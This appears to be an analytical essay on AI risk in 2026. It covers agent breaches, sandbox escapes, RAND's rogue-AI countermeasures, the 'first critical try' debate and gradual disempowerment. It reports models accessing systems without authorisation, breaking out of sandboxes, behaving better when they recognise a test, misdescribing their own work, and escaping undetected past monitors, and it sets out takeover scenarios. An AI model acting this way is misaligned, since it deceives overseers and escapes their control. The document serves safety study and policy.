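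Most of the delay occurred at OpenAI. It found the breach only by searching the records of billions of past runs, and then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. Its email went to an address for tips from the public and sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister complained that disclosure had taken too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The direct harm was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in.

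A false police tip took almost as long to come to light. On 18 July, Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an officer.

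The spam label prevented the harm even though nobody knew that an AI system had written the tip, so people can contain some harms without detecting their cause. But a more convincing tip might have got through, and for 81 days nobody outside Anthropic could have connected it with odd submissions elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended behaviour on real websites, all with minimal effects.

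Large harms may be harder to miss than small ones, partly because victims have a reason to look even if the developer doesn't. When an OpenAI agent hacked the company Hugging Face, others contained the intrusion and alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed, according to the sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. However, the early stages of a catastrophe might look much more like the Medicare case than like a disaster, since gaining access to a computer or deleting a backup may hurt nobody that day. If damage grew by 10% a day, as in the earlier example of the race between drift and correction, people would have had until the seventeenth day to respond, but OpenAI may have needed 54 days just to notice.

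Developers are getting better at searching their own records. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of Claude's cybersecurity tests and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

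A person reading one transcript a minute, day and night, would need more than 17 years to read 9.2 million, so it is understandable that Anthropic used an AI reviewer. But this means Anthropic relies on Claude to report Claude's misconduct. Finding four incidents that people already knew about is also a rather easy test. The method works only for systems that run on the developer's computers, because a copy running elsewhere would leave no transcript for Anthropic to search.

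### Working out who is responsible

A government can know that something is wrong without knowing whom to stop. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as senior American officials who advise the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

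The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, so a wrong guess could be worse than no response. A hostile AI system would also have a reason to make its attack look like the work of a rival country.

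The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. These steps are probably the most useful idea to come out of the exercise, because they let people begin to stop the harm before they know who or what caused it.

Carrying them out would have been difficult, because the players did not know which systems were most at risk, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible or how badly it would hurt the public. Private companies, some of them abroad, own and run many of the machines. The players wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a channel to China that the two governments had set up in advance. In one run they realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems, so they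 could not trust their own communications. Two groups discussed whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspect machines, but neither group could reach agreement, because a frightened public might smash equipment needed for the recovery.

Many players thought that by this stage an effective response might be nearly impossible. That is weak evidence about real AI systems, because the scenario stipulated that the agents had already spread everywhere. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. The players' views on preparation are more informative. They believed the United States had neither a plan for such a crisis nor the means to carry one out.

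### When does an off switch work?

Stopping an AI system is fairly easy while it runs in a few known places and little depends on it. In the July test of Mythos 5, AISI's staff contained the incident about an hour after they discovered it. An article in Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, so shutting down one would not stop them. The companies can still stop all the copies they control, so this alone is not a serious obstacle. It would be harder to stop unauthorised copies on machines whose owners may not know about them.

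Suppose people have a 99% chance of finding and removing each unauthorised copy, independently of the others. If there are *N* copies, the chance that none survives is

0.99ᴺ.

| Copies | Chance of removing them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

With 1,000 copies, people would on average miss ten. If those ten doubled in number every day, there would be 1,000 again within a week. A second search would then be no easier than the first, and the copies might have learned how people found the others. But a large model needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which reduces the number of places to search and makes the chips' owner more likely to notice.

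Dependence can defeat an off switch even if there is only one copy. Let *p* be the probability that a system is hostile, *H* the harm it will do if it is hostile and people leave it running, and *C* the harm of switching it off. Switching it off prevents more harm than it causes if *pH* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*H*.

If *H* is 1,000 and *C* is 1, a suspicion of 0.1% is enough to justify switching the system off. If hospitals, banks and power stations come to rely on the system and *C* rises to 300, people would need to be more than 30% sure that it was hostile. A system that behaved well until it was ready to act might never give them that much evidence. The people who decide may also not bear both kinds of harm. A company that switched off its own system would lose its customers, while most of the harm from leaving it on might fall on others.

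This kind of failure is easier to prevent than the spread of hidden copies. A hospital that can still work on paper, or a power company that has practised running its plant by hand, loses less when the system is shut off. Lowering *C* lets people act on weaker evidence, and they can make these preparations years before they have reason to suspect a particular system.

### RAND's three last resorts

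In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what people could do if a hostile AI system had spread across the world's computers and threatened humanity. He looks only at measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice.

| Measure | Purpose | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Damage the electronics the system runs on | Very uncertain effect, huge damage to society and a risk of nuclear war |
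| Global internet shutdown | Stop copies from spreading and coordinating | Probably incomplete, harmful to essential services, and does not remove the system |
| Specialised counter-AI | Take computing power away from the system, or find and delete its copies | Relatively more likely to work, but speculative and hard to control |

An electromagnetic pulse can destroy unprotected electronics, but ordinary buildings weaken it, and the only way to find out how well data centres would withstand one is to try it. In Vermeer's rough example, covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 nuclear explosions, which other nuclear powers could easily mistake for the start of a war. The pulse would also wreck power grids, leaving people badly weakened in their fight against the AI system if it survived in protected machines.

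The internet has no central switch. Its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail, and a government would need the cooperation of many foreign companies to bring down most of it. Vermeer doubts that even shutting down most of the internet would isolate a very capable system, which might set up its own routes. A successful shutdown would only stop the system from spreading further. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer, and organise that work without the internet.

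Vermeer discusses two sorts of counter-AI. One would multiply and use up the computing power that the hostile system needs, and the other would hunt for the hostile system's copies and delete them. Either kind might be too weak to win if it were restricted enough to stay under human control, but with fewer restrictions it might become a second hostile system. Even a built-in off switch could be a liability, since the hostile system might discover it. The defenders would have one advantage, because they could give their system whole data centres while the hostile one had to steal its computing power piece by piece.

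Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, so governments should coordinate in advance and, above all, prevent such a crisis. He considers an extreme case, in which the system can also survive without human maintainers. He deliberately left out local measures, and notes that where people can identify specific targets, cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a pulse. The paper is a strong argument against waiting until a system has spread everywhere, but it gives no reason to think that people could not stop one earlier.

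### How a repair to most of the web succeeded

In October 2026, people repaired a serious weakness in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites, before attackers could make much use of it. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, recounts that researchers had found several bugs in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team, with some help from AI, showed that attackers could. It told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, and over the following months the largest web hosts received fixes in confidence. The public release came on 21 October, and the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) urged everyone who ran PHP to update at once. The mass hacking Whittaker had expected did not happen.

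According to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), the need for consensus and a shortage of specialists had slowed work on one flaw for months, and a leak then forced an early release. Amazon saw some attacks from before the announcement, so a few skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Many servers still had no fix when Whittaker wrote at the end of October. In November the project released fixes for seven more critical flaws, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, notes that one of them existed because the October repair was incomplete.

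By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction. This question is hard to answer after any successful repair, because nobody can observe the attacks that the repair prevented. Whittaker thinks luck played a part, since the flaws were difficult to exploit.

The repair worked mainly because defenders knew about the danger months before most attackers did. They also had a central organisation that could write the fix and a few large companies that could quickly protect much of the web. A hostile AI system that found such a flaw first would not give anyone months of warning. But AI also helps defenders look for flaws, so they might find the next one first.

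Undoing damage can also depend on who is allowed to undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed (ASD, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The gym's staff presumably could once they knew, so the harm was reversible by the definition used in this debate.

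### Safeguards that only need to buy time

Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more optimistic about protecting important systems than Vermeer is about fighting an AI that has already spread. They borrow their approach from security engineering, in which engineers assume that any defence may fail and ask how hard it would be for an attacker to get past it. They want defences to rest on limits that apply even to a superintelligence: some calculations take too many steps to finish, no one can extract information from data that does not contain it, signals need a path, and machines need energy.

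Their example is a superintelligence that wants to read a private message between two people. As its assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, the two people add layers of defence. They take their keys off the network, shield their equipment against stray signals and adopt ciphers that should resist quantum computers. No single layer has to hold for ever, because each one takes the attacker time and energy to break and gives people another chance to notice the attack and respond.

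Delaying an attack helps only if someone is watching for it. Suppose an attacker must defeat four layers of defense, each of which takes ten days, and defenders have a 3% chance of noticing the attack on any given day. The attacker has a 74% chance of getting through one layer unnoticed, but only a 30% chance of getting through all four. If the daily chance of detection is 1%, the chance of getting through all four unnoticed rises to 67%. The Medicare breach and the police tip suggest that detection is currently the weak part of this plan, so better monitoring might add more protection than a fifth layer.

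*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their report, objects that people have already defeated several of the defences the report recommends, including keeping computers off the internet. This is a good reply to the report's suggestion, which the commentary quotes, that many existing safeguards "might be sufficient" against an arbitrarily intelligent agent. It is a weaker reply to the claim that safeguards cause delay, since even a safeguard that can be defeated takes time to defeat. The commentary is more convincing when it describes how much work is needed. Engineers would have to test and retest the defences of weapons, water supplies, power stations and much else, which could take years, and AI abilities might grow faster than that. It also notes that an advantage of defending the targets themselves is that this works against anyone's AI system,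 including one that a criminal controls.

People benefit from the laws of physics only if they set things up correctly. A computer with no connection cannot send a message to the internet, but in the four Anthropic incidents the testers wrongly thought they had such a computer. Limits on computation also restrict the defenders. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in the journal version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that these limits make total containment impossible in principle, though Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not claim that containment could be total.

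### Two computational limits that moved in 2026

Most of the computational limits that protect secrets are assumptions. Experts have looked for a fast way to break the protection and found none, but they have not proved that none exists. Two results from 2026 show how such assumptions can change.

One concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. It asks whether *n* variables can each take the value true or false in a way that satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that no method could do fundamentally better, in the sense that for some constant *c* above 0, every method would need at least about

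2ᶜⁿ steps

on the hardest problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it, with a proof that a computer had checked. Lance Fortnow, who studies the difficulty of computational problems, described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published a refutation of its own. There are methods for which the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support.

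Refuting the hypothesis would not by itself break any cipher. The hypothesis concerns how running time grows as problems become very large, while a cipher has a key of a fixed size. A method that took 2 to the power *n*/log₂ *n* steps, for example, would refute the hypothesis. To use it against a cipher with a 128-bit key, an attacker would have to express the cipher as a 3-SAT problem, which might need 10,000 variables. The method would then take about 2⁷⁵³ steps. Trying every key would take only 2¹²⁸, and even that is far beyond any existing computer. A better method might still threaten some ciphers, but someone would have to find it and show that it was fast at the sizes people use.

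The other, more practical result concerns RSA, a widely used encryption method that relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. The public record for RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. It rose to 862 bits on 3 September 2026 and to 896 bits on 19 September, with the factorisation by Weis described earlier. Neither record required a mathematical breakthrough, and 2,048-bit keys are still too large to factor.

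Defenders can respond to such progress by using longer keys, but that protects only new messages. Anyone who copied an old message encrypted with a short key can keep the copy until they are able to read it, and defenders cannot make it secret again. A message that must stay private for decades therefore needs encryption that can withstand the computers that will exist by then.

### A cipher that does not depend on computing power

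The last layer in Vermeer and Heitzenrater's example is the one-time pad, and neither result affects it. To send the four bits 1011, the sender takes a random key of the same length, such as 0110, and flips each message bit where the key has a 1, which gives 1101. The receiver, who has the same key, flips the same bits back.

An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing about which message it was. The key 0110 turns it into 1011, but the key 1101 turns it into 0000, and there is exactly one key for each of the 16 possible messages. As all the keys are equally likely, for any message *M* and transmitted text *T*,

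P(*M* | *T*) = P(*M*).

Seeing the text does not change the probability of any message. A faster computer or a superintelligence could list all 16 possibilities sooner, but could not determine which one is right.

This guarantee holds only if the key is truly random, secret and at least as long as the message, and nobody uses any part of it twice. The two sides also have to exchange the key safely in advance, which is why people rarely use one-time pads for ordinary communication. Storage is no longer much of an obstacle. A page of 3,000 characters needs a key of 3,000 bytes, so a one-terabyte drive can store enough key for about 330 million pages.

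Governments could therefore prepare some of the trusted communications that players wanted in RAND's exercise by exchanging drives before a crisis. They would need simple machines, kept off every network, to encrypt and decrypt the messages, because an AI system that controlled those machines could read the text before encryption. They would also need a separate way to detect tampering, because the pad hides a message's contents but doesn't stop someone who can guess them from changing bits in transit. Someone who controls the line can also block the message.

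## Can smaller failures teach enough before an irreversible one?

Few defences work as planned the first time. Engineers usually discover a defence's weak points when it fails, and then repair them, as PHP's developers did in November when they fixed a flaw their October repair had left. This works only if people survive the failure and still have the means to make the repair. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people will run out of survivable failures before they know how to control a superintelligence. Others think smaller failures could teach people what they need to know.

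### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky grants that people can gather a lot of information from weaker systems. His argument has three steps.

1. People have to develop their safety methods on AI systems that could not kill everyone.
2. The methods then have to work on the first system that could.
3. The two situations differ in ways that matter. One difference is unavoidable, since the second system would win if it turned against people, and a capable system would know this.

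When Yudkowsky restated the argument in 2026, he illustrated the third step with money. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because a dishonest borrower may think only the billion is worth stealing. He now suggests calling this the "irretrievability problem", since he thinks people keep misunderstanding the phrase "one shot".

### A lost probe and a fallen country

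Besides Viking 1, Yudkowsky uses the example of Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. Controllers lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators think that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the probe got its engine ready. NASA had experience with earlier probes, understood the chemistry and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity. One commenter noted that no sensor measured the build-up of vapour, so nobody could start to correct it.

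The Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France began to build in 1929, is his example of experience that misled people. French commanders had studied the First World War and believed that an invading army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forests, giving France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 German forces came through before the French were ready, and France fell.

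Several commenters corrected the history, explaining that France had built the forts to push any German attack north into Belgium and the Netherlands, where its army and its allies planned to meet it. The forts largely did this. The disaster happened when other German forces broke through a weak part of the front near the Ardennes and encircled the armies that had gone north. French war games had shown that this might happen, but the high command dismissed the warning. Another commenter mentioned Eben-Emael, a Belgian fortress that German glider troops took by surprise with a new portable explosive.

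With these corrections, the example supports Yudkowsky's argument less well. A safe rehearsal had produced the right warning, so France failed partly because it did not use what it had already learned. Eben-Emael supports his argument better, because nobody had attacked a fortress that way before and no earlier battle could have exposed the weakness.

Two failures are also weak evidence of how often first tries fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing. They usually do this by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew the same type of landing craft to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. It is much less clear how anyone could rehearse so closely for a superintelligence.

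### Learning something and learning enough

People on both sides often run three claims together:

- There will be a first critical try.
- People can learn nothing useful before it.
- People cannot learn enough before it.

In a reply to *AGI Ruin*, the researcher Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of often conflating the first claim with the second. Christiano expects people to learn a lot about controlling AI through experiments and trial and error. The researcher Sam Marks objected that the phrase "first critical try" plays down the value of non-critical tries. Carlsmith likewise stresses that people can learn from any failure short of an existential catastrophe.

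Yudkowsky says he never held the second claim, and hardly anyone would defend it. The first claim is not very worrying by itself. In Carlsmith's example, drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because poison would kill the drinker, but poison is so unlikely that nobody minds. The dispute is therefore about the third claim.

People could learn "a lot", in Christiano's words, from smaller failures and still leave a fatal fault unfixed. Suppose there are ten independent faults, any one of which would be fatal in a system that could take over. Each has a 90% chance of appearing earlier, in a weaker system, where people find it and fix it. On average they will fix nine of the ten, but the chance that they fix all ten is only 35%. If each fault has a 99% chance of appearing early, the chance of fixing them all is 90%. The example is simplified, since some real faults would not be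 fatal and one repair may remove several.

The answer depends on which faults appear early. Marks argues that AI systems may start to deceive people before they can do it competently, which would give researchers chances to catch them. Carlsmith adds that people might catch a system in a failed takeover attempt and learn from it. Yudkowsky, however, expects a system that reasons well to hold back until it can win.

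Each of these expectations fits a different kind of fault. A system that cheats out of habit will probably cheat while it is weak, and people will see it. A system that cooperates only because it is weak may give no such warning unless it overestimates its strength. People might still detect it through interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and one commenter hopes this could turn some critical failures into ordinary ones. Yudkowsky is pessimistic, arguing that NASA understood conditions in space far better than anyone understands the inside of a language model. He is right about the comparison, but interpretability would not have to explain everything a model does to reveal a particular intention.

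### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith makes the idea of a first critical try more precise by linking it to a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an AI system, or a group of them, could disempower all humans if it tried. Until some system or group reaches that position, people are safe from this outcome because no AI system can bring it about. Afterwards, their safety depends on the systems choosing not to. People may not notice when a system or group reaches that position.

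He distinguishes four kinds of advantage. The last column of the table applies his scheme to restricted channels.

| Kind | What a takeover would need | How restricted channels could help |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system tries, without help from others | They could prevent it, if they hold and the permitted outputs have little leverage |
| Coordinated | Several systems try together | They could stop the systems from communicating unobserved |
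| Short-term correlated | Many systems seek power at about the same time, without coordinating | They could limit what each system can seize, but cutting links between systems is not enough |
| Long-term correlated | Many systems seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | They could slow each system down, giving people time to deal with one before the next |

Carlsmith proposes trying to ensure that no single AI system ever holds a unilateral advantage. The rest of the world would stay strong enough to resist any one system by spreading power widely and continually improving its defences. Restricting a system's channels serves the same purpose by keeping the system weak.

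People may need other AI systems to keep the strongest one in check, for example by detecting its attempts to break into computers. But those systems might join it and all take over together, so a measure that prevents one system from taking over alone can help a group to do so. Carlsmith suggests relying partly on AI systems that are not agents and on ordinary technology that people can verify, and preventing AI systems from coordinating. He thinks this could be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat better than humans, but that it would be difficult against much more capable ones.

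Systems can also act at the same time without communicating. A war or a natural disaster might make seizing power look promising to many of them at once, or one system's open rebellion might lead others to join. Copies of the same model seem especially likely to react alike. People may recover from one system's escape before the next if the two are six months apart, but they may not if the gap is only a few days.

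A restricted AI system can fail many times without doing irreversible harm, so restrictions postpone the first try where failure could be irreversible and give people more practice before it. But they also make that practice less realistic. Good behaviour from a system that can only answer questions is weak evidence of how it would behave with a bank account and ten thousand copies of itself.

### Does the attacker get only one try too?

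A system that attempts a takeover, like an attacker aiming for extinction, may get only one try. One commenter asked whether the first takeover attempt would probably fail, for the same reasons that Yudkowsky expects people to fail on their first try. Another replied that when both sides get one try, a side only has to make fewer mistakes than the other to succeed. Germany's invasion of France was also a single gamble, and it succeeded.

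This is a good reply to anyone who infers from "only one try" that humans will almost certainly lose. But an AI system may be able to wait and choose its moment, while people have to be ready all the time. A failed attempt also removes only one attacker. Another system can try the following year unless people respond by making later attempts much harder, and one commenter doubted that such a response would last.

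An AI system that expects its developer to replace it within months may have to act soon, even though its chances are poor. People would probably learn more from a serious attempt that failed than from any laboratory test, provided they recognised what had happened.

### A small risk, repeated

People who survive the first critical try may face another if they go on to build a more capable system. Even small risks add up over repeated tries. If each try carries an independent 1% risk of ruin, the chance of ruin at some point in a hundred tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

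| Risk per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

These totals depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that a safety method has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and works every time if it doesn't. A hundred uses of the method then carry a total risk of 1%, the same as one use. Real risks probably fall between these extremes, because companies would use different methods on different systems, but many of those methods would share weaknesses.

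In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine how humanity might survive powerful AI. They think the risks are independent enough to add up over thousands of years. They argue that nearly every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a human overseer or a shutdown switch. AI could help make AI safer, but they expect periods when a new ability outpaces the existing safeguards, and enough such periods would eventually be fatal. They also worry that developers would respond to a safe system by building a more powerful one.

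People who learn from each try could lower the risk of the next. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every time, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many tries there are. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post pointed out that the risk on the *n*th try has to fall faster than 1/*n* to keep ruin from becoming certain in the long run. At exactly that rate (1% on the first try, 0.5% on the second, 0.33% on the third), the total risk does approach 100%, but it is only about 13% after a million tries and reaches 50% after roughly 10³⁰. Even fairly slow learning would therefore make repeated risk much less frightening, if it kept pace with the growing abilities of new systems.

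Accidents can also lead people to stop developing a technology. Cappelen and his co-authors mention the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which made it harder to build reactors although it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal almost everywhere.

They argue that preventing a smaller disaster can remove the warning that would have prevented a larger one. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts further development, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one avoids the harm it would do and any single accident may have little effect on policy. Publishing near misses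 is a much better way to provide the warning, because it doesn't require a city to be destroyed.

### What have the failures of 2026 taught?

Anthropic and AISI have both learned from failures that did little or no lasting damage. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the first three of the four cases described earlier (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). Anthropic then raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

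The models themselves also seem to behave better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. This is some evidence that trial and error can work.

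But Mythos 5.2's behavior outside a test is less clear. In 96% of runs in a test AISI conducted before the model's release, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Considering this possibility is different from believing it, and a model may believe it without behaving differently. Still, a little arithmetic shows why the figure matters. Suppose that the 96% also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test, and that Mythos 5.2 went out of bounds in 39% of the runs in which it suspected nothing, which was the overall rate for Mythos 5. If it did so in only 1.6% of the other runs, the total would be

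0.96 × 1.6% + 0.04 × 39% ≈ 3.1%.

The new result could therefore have come from a model that was no better than Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing. There is no evidence that this happened, but the 3.1% figure alone is not enough to rule it out. Ruling it out would require Anthropic to report separately on the runs in which the model showed no sign of suspicion.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar complaint. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 while it worked, and in 43% of the transcripts from one set of audits it found signs that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice. For three earlier models the figures were between 32% and 36%. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

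A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards, in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a statement that this was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

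peralice calls these results very tentative, since they come from a few days' work, and the comparison used a single situation. The same post describes a wider set of tests in which Fable 5.2 at first seemed almost unbelievably honest. When an automatic grader accused it of cheating, the grader looked mistaken. On closer inspection, the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. This looks like the problem Yudkowsky describes, in which the improvement is greatest in the situations that most resemble a test.

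Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is evaluating them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the replays of the July incident because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

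Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones, so people can still learn a lot from a failed test even though a passed test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model states in its reasoning that everything is simulated. That is sensible, because when Mythos 5 attacked a real person, it gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated.

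People also have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. In another of AISI's experiments, researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to leave the least protected sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

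Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but models now need to write less of it. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Marks hoped that AI systems would go through a stage of trying to deceive people and doing it badly. The incidents of 2026 suggest that there is such a stage, but if these trends continue, it may be short.

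## Can many small influences add up to a permanent loss?

If people hand over more and more of their decisions to thousands of AI systems that each give sensible advice or carry out one narrow task, they might eventually be unable to change course. A monitoring program can catch a system that tries to leave its sandbox, but it would find nothing wrong in this case because no system broke a rule.

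### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive type, a superintelligence sets off an abrupt, large-scale event that reaches nearly every part of society, with nothing to slow it down. In the accumulative type, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that reinforce one another and weaken society's resilience, until some trigger causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

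Kasirzadeh uses a story set in 2040 to show how separate harms can add up to a catastrophe. Fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people no longer trust the governments that watch them. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises end up at war. The attack does so much damage because the earlier harms have used up society's ability to recover.

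*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a similar process, in which the combined harm is much greater than the sum of the separate harms. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. The argument therefore doesn't require an AI system to escape confinement. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible, and deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as improving defences against cyberattacks.

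Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could reach everyone but not why nobody would recover, and most economies did recover from the pandemic.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to permanent loss that doesn't need a collapse. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems can do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions have one less reason to treat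 people well, and people lose much of their bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues offer rentier states as evidence. The governments of these countries live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, and they tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse an order. A government with automated police would not face that risk of refusal.

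The evidence from rentier states is suggestive, but states can protect people even when they don't need them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work and do not serve in the army, yet democracies spend heavily on them because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting is also at risk, since politicians may come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

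Disempowerment can be relative, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, or absolute, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment could look like success. Suppose the part of the economy that serves people makes up 90% of the total and grows by 2% a year, while the part that serves AI systems makes up 10% and grows by 10% a year. After 50 years, people are 2.7 times as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen to 17%. If the two parts then compete for land and energy, the part that serves AI systems could outbid people.

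Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one can simply move the problem. For example, if the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, but the government no longer depends on them.

### Advice that people stop checking

A person is free to ignore any piece of advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks whether that freedom survives a long relationship with an adviser that can only send messages. In the model, a person does what the adviser recommends with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each message, ε changes to

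(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

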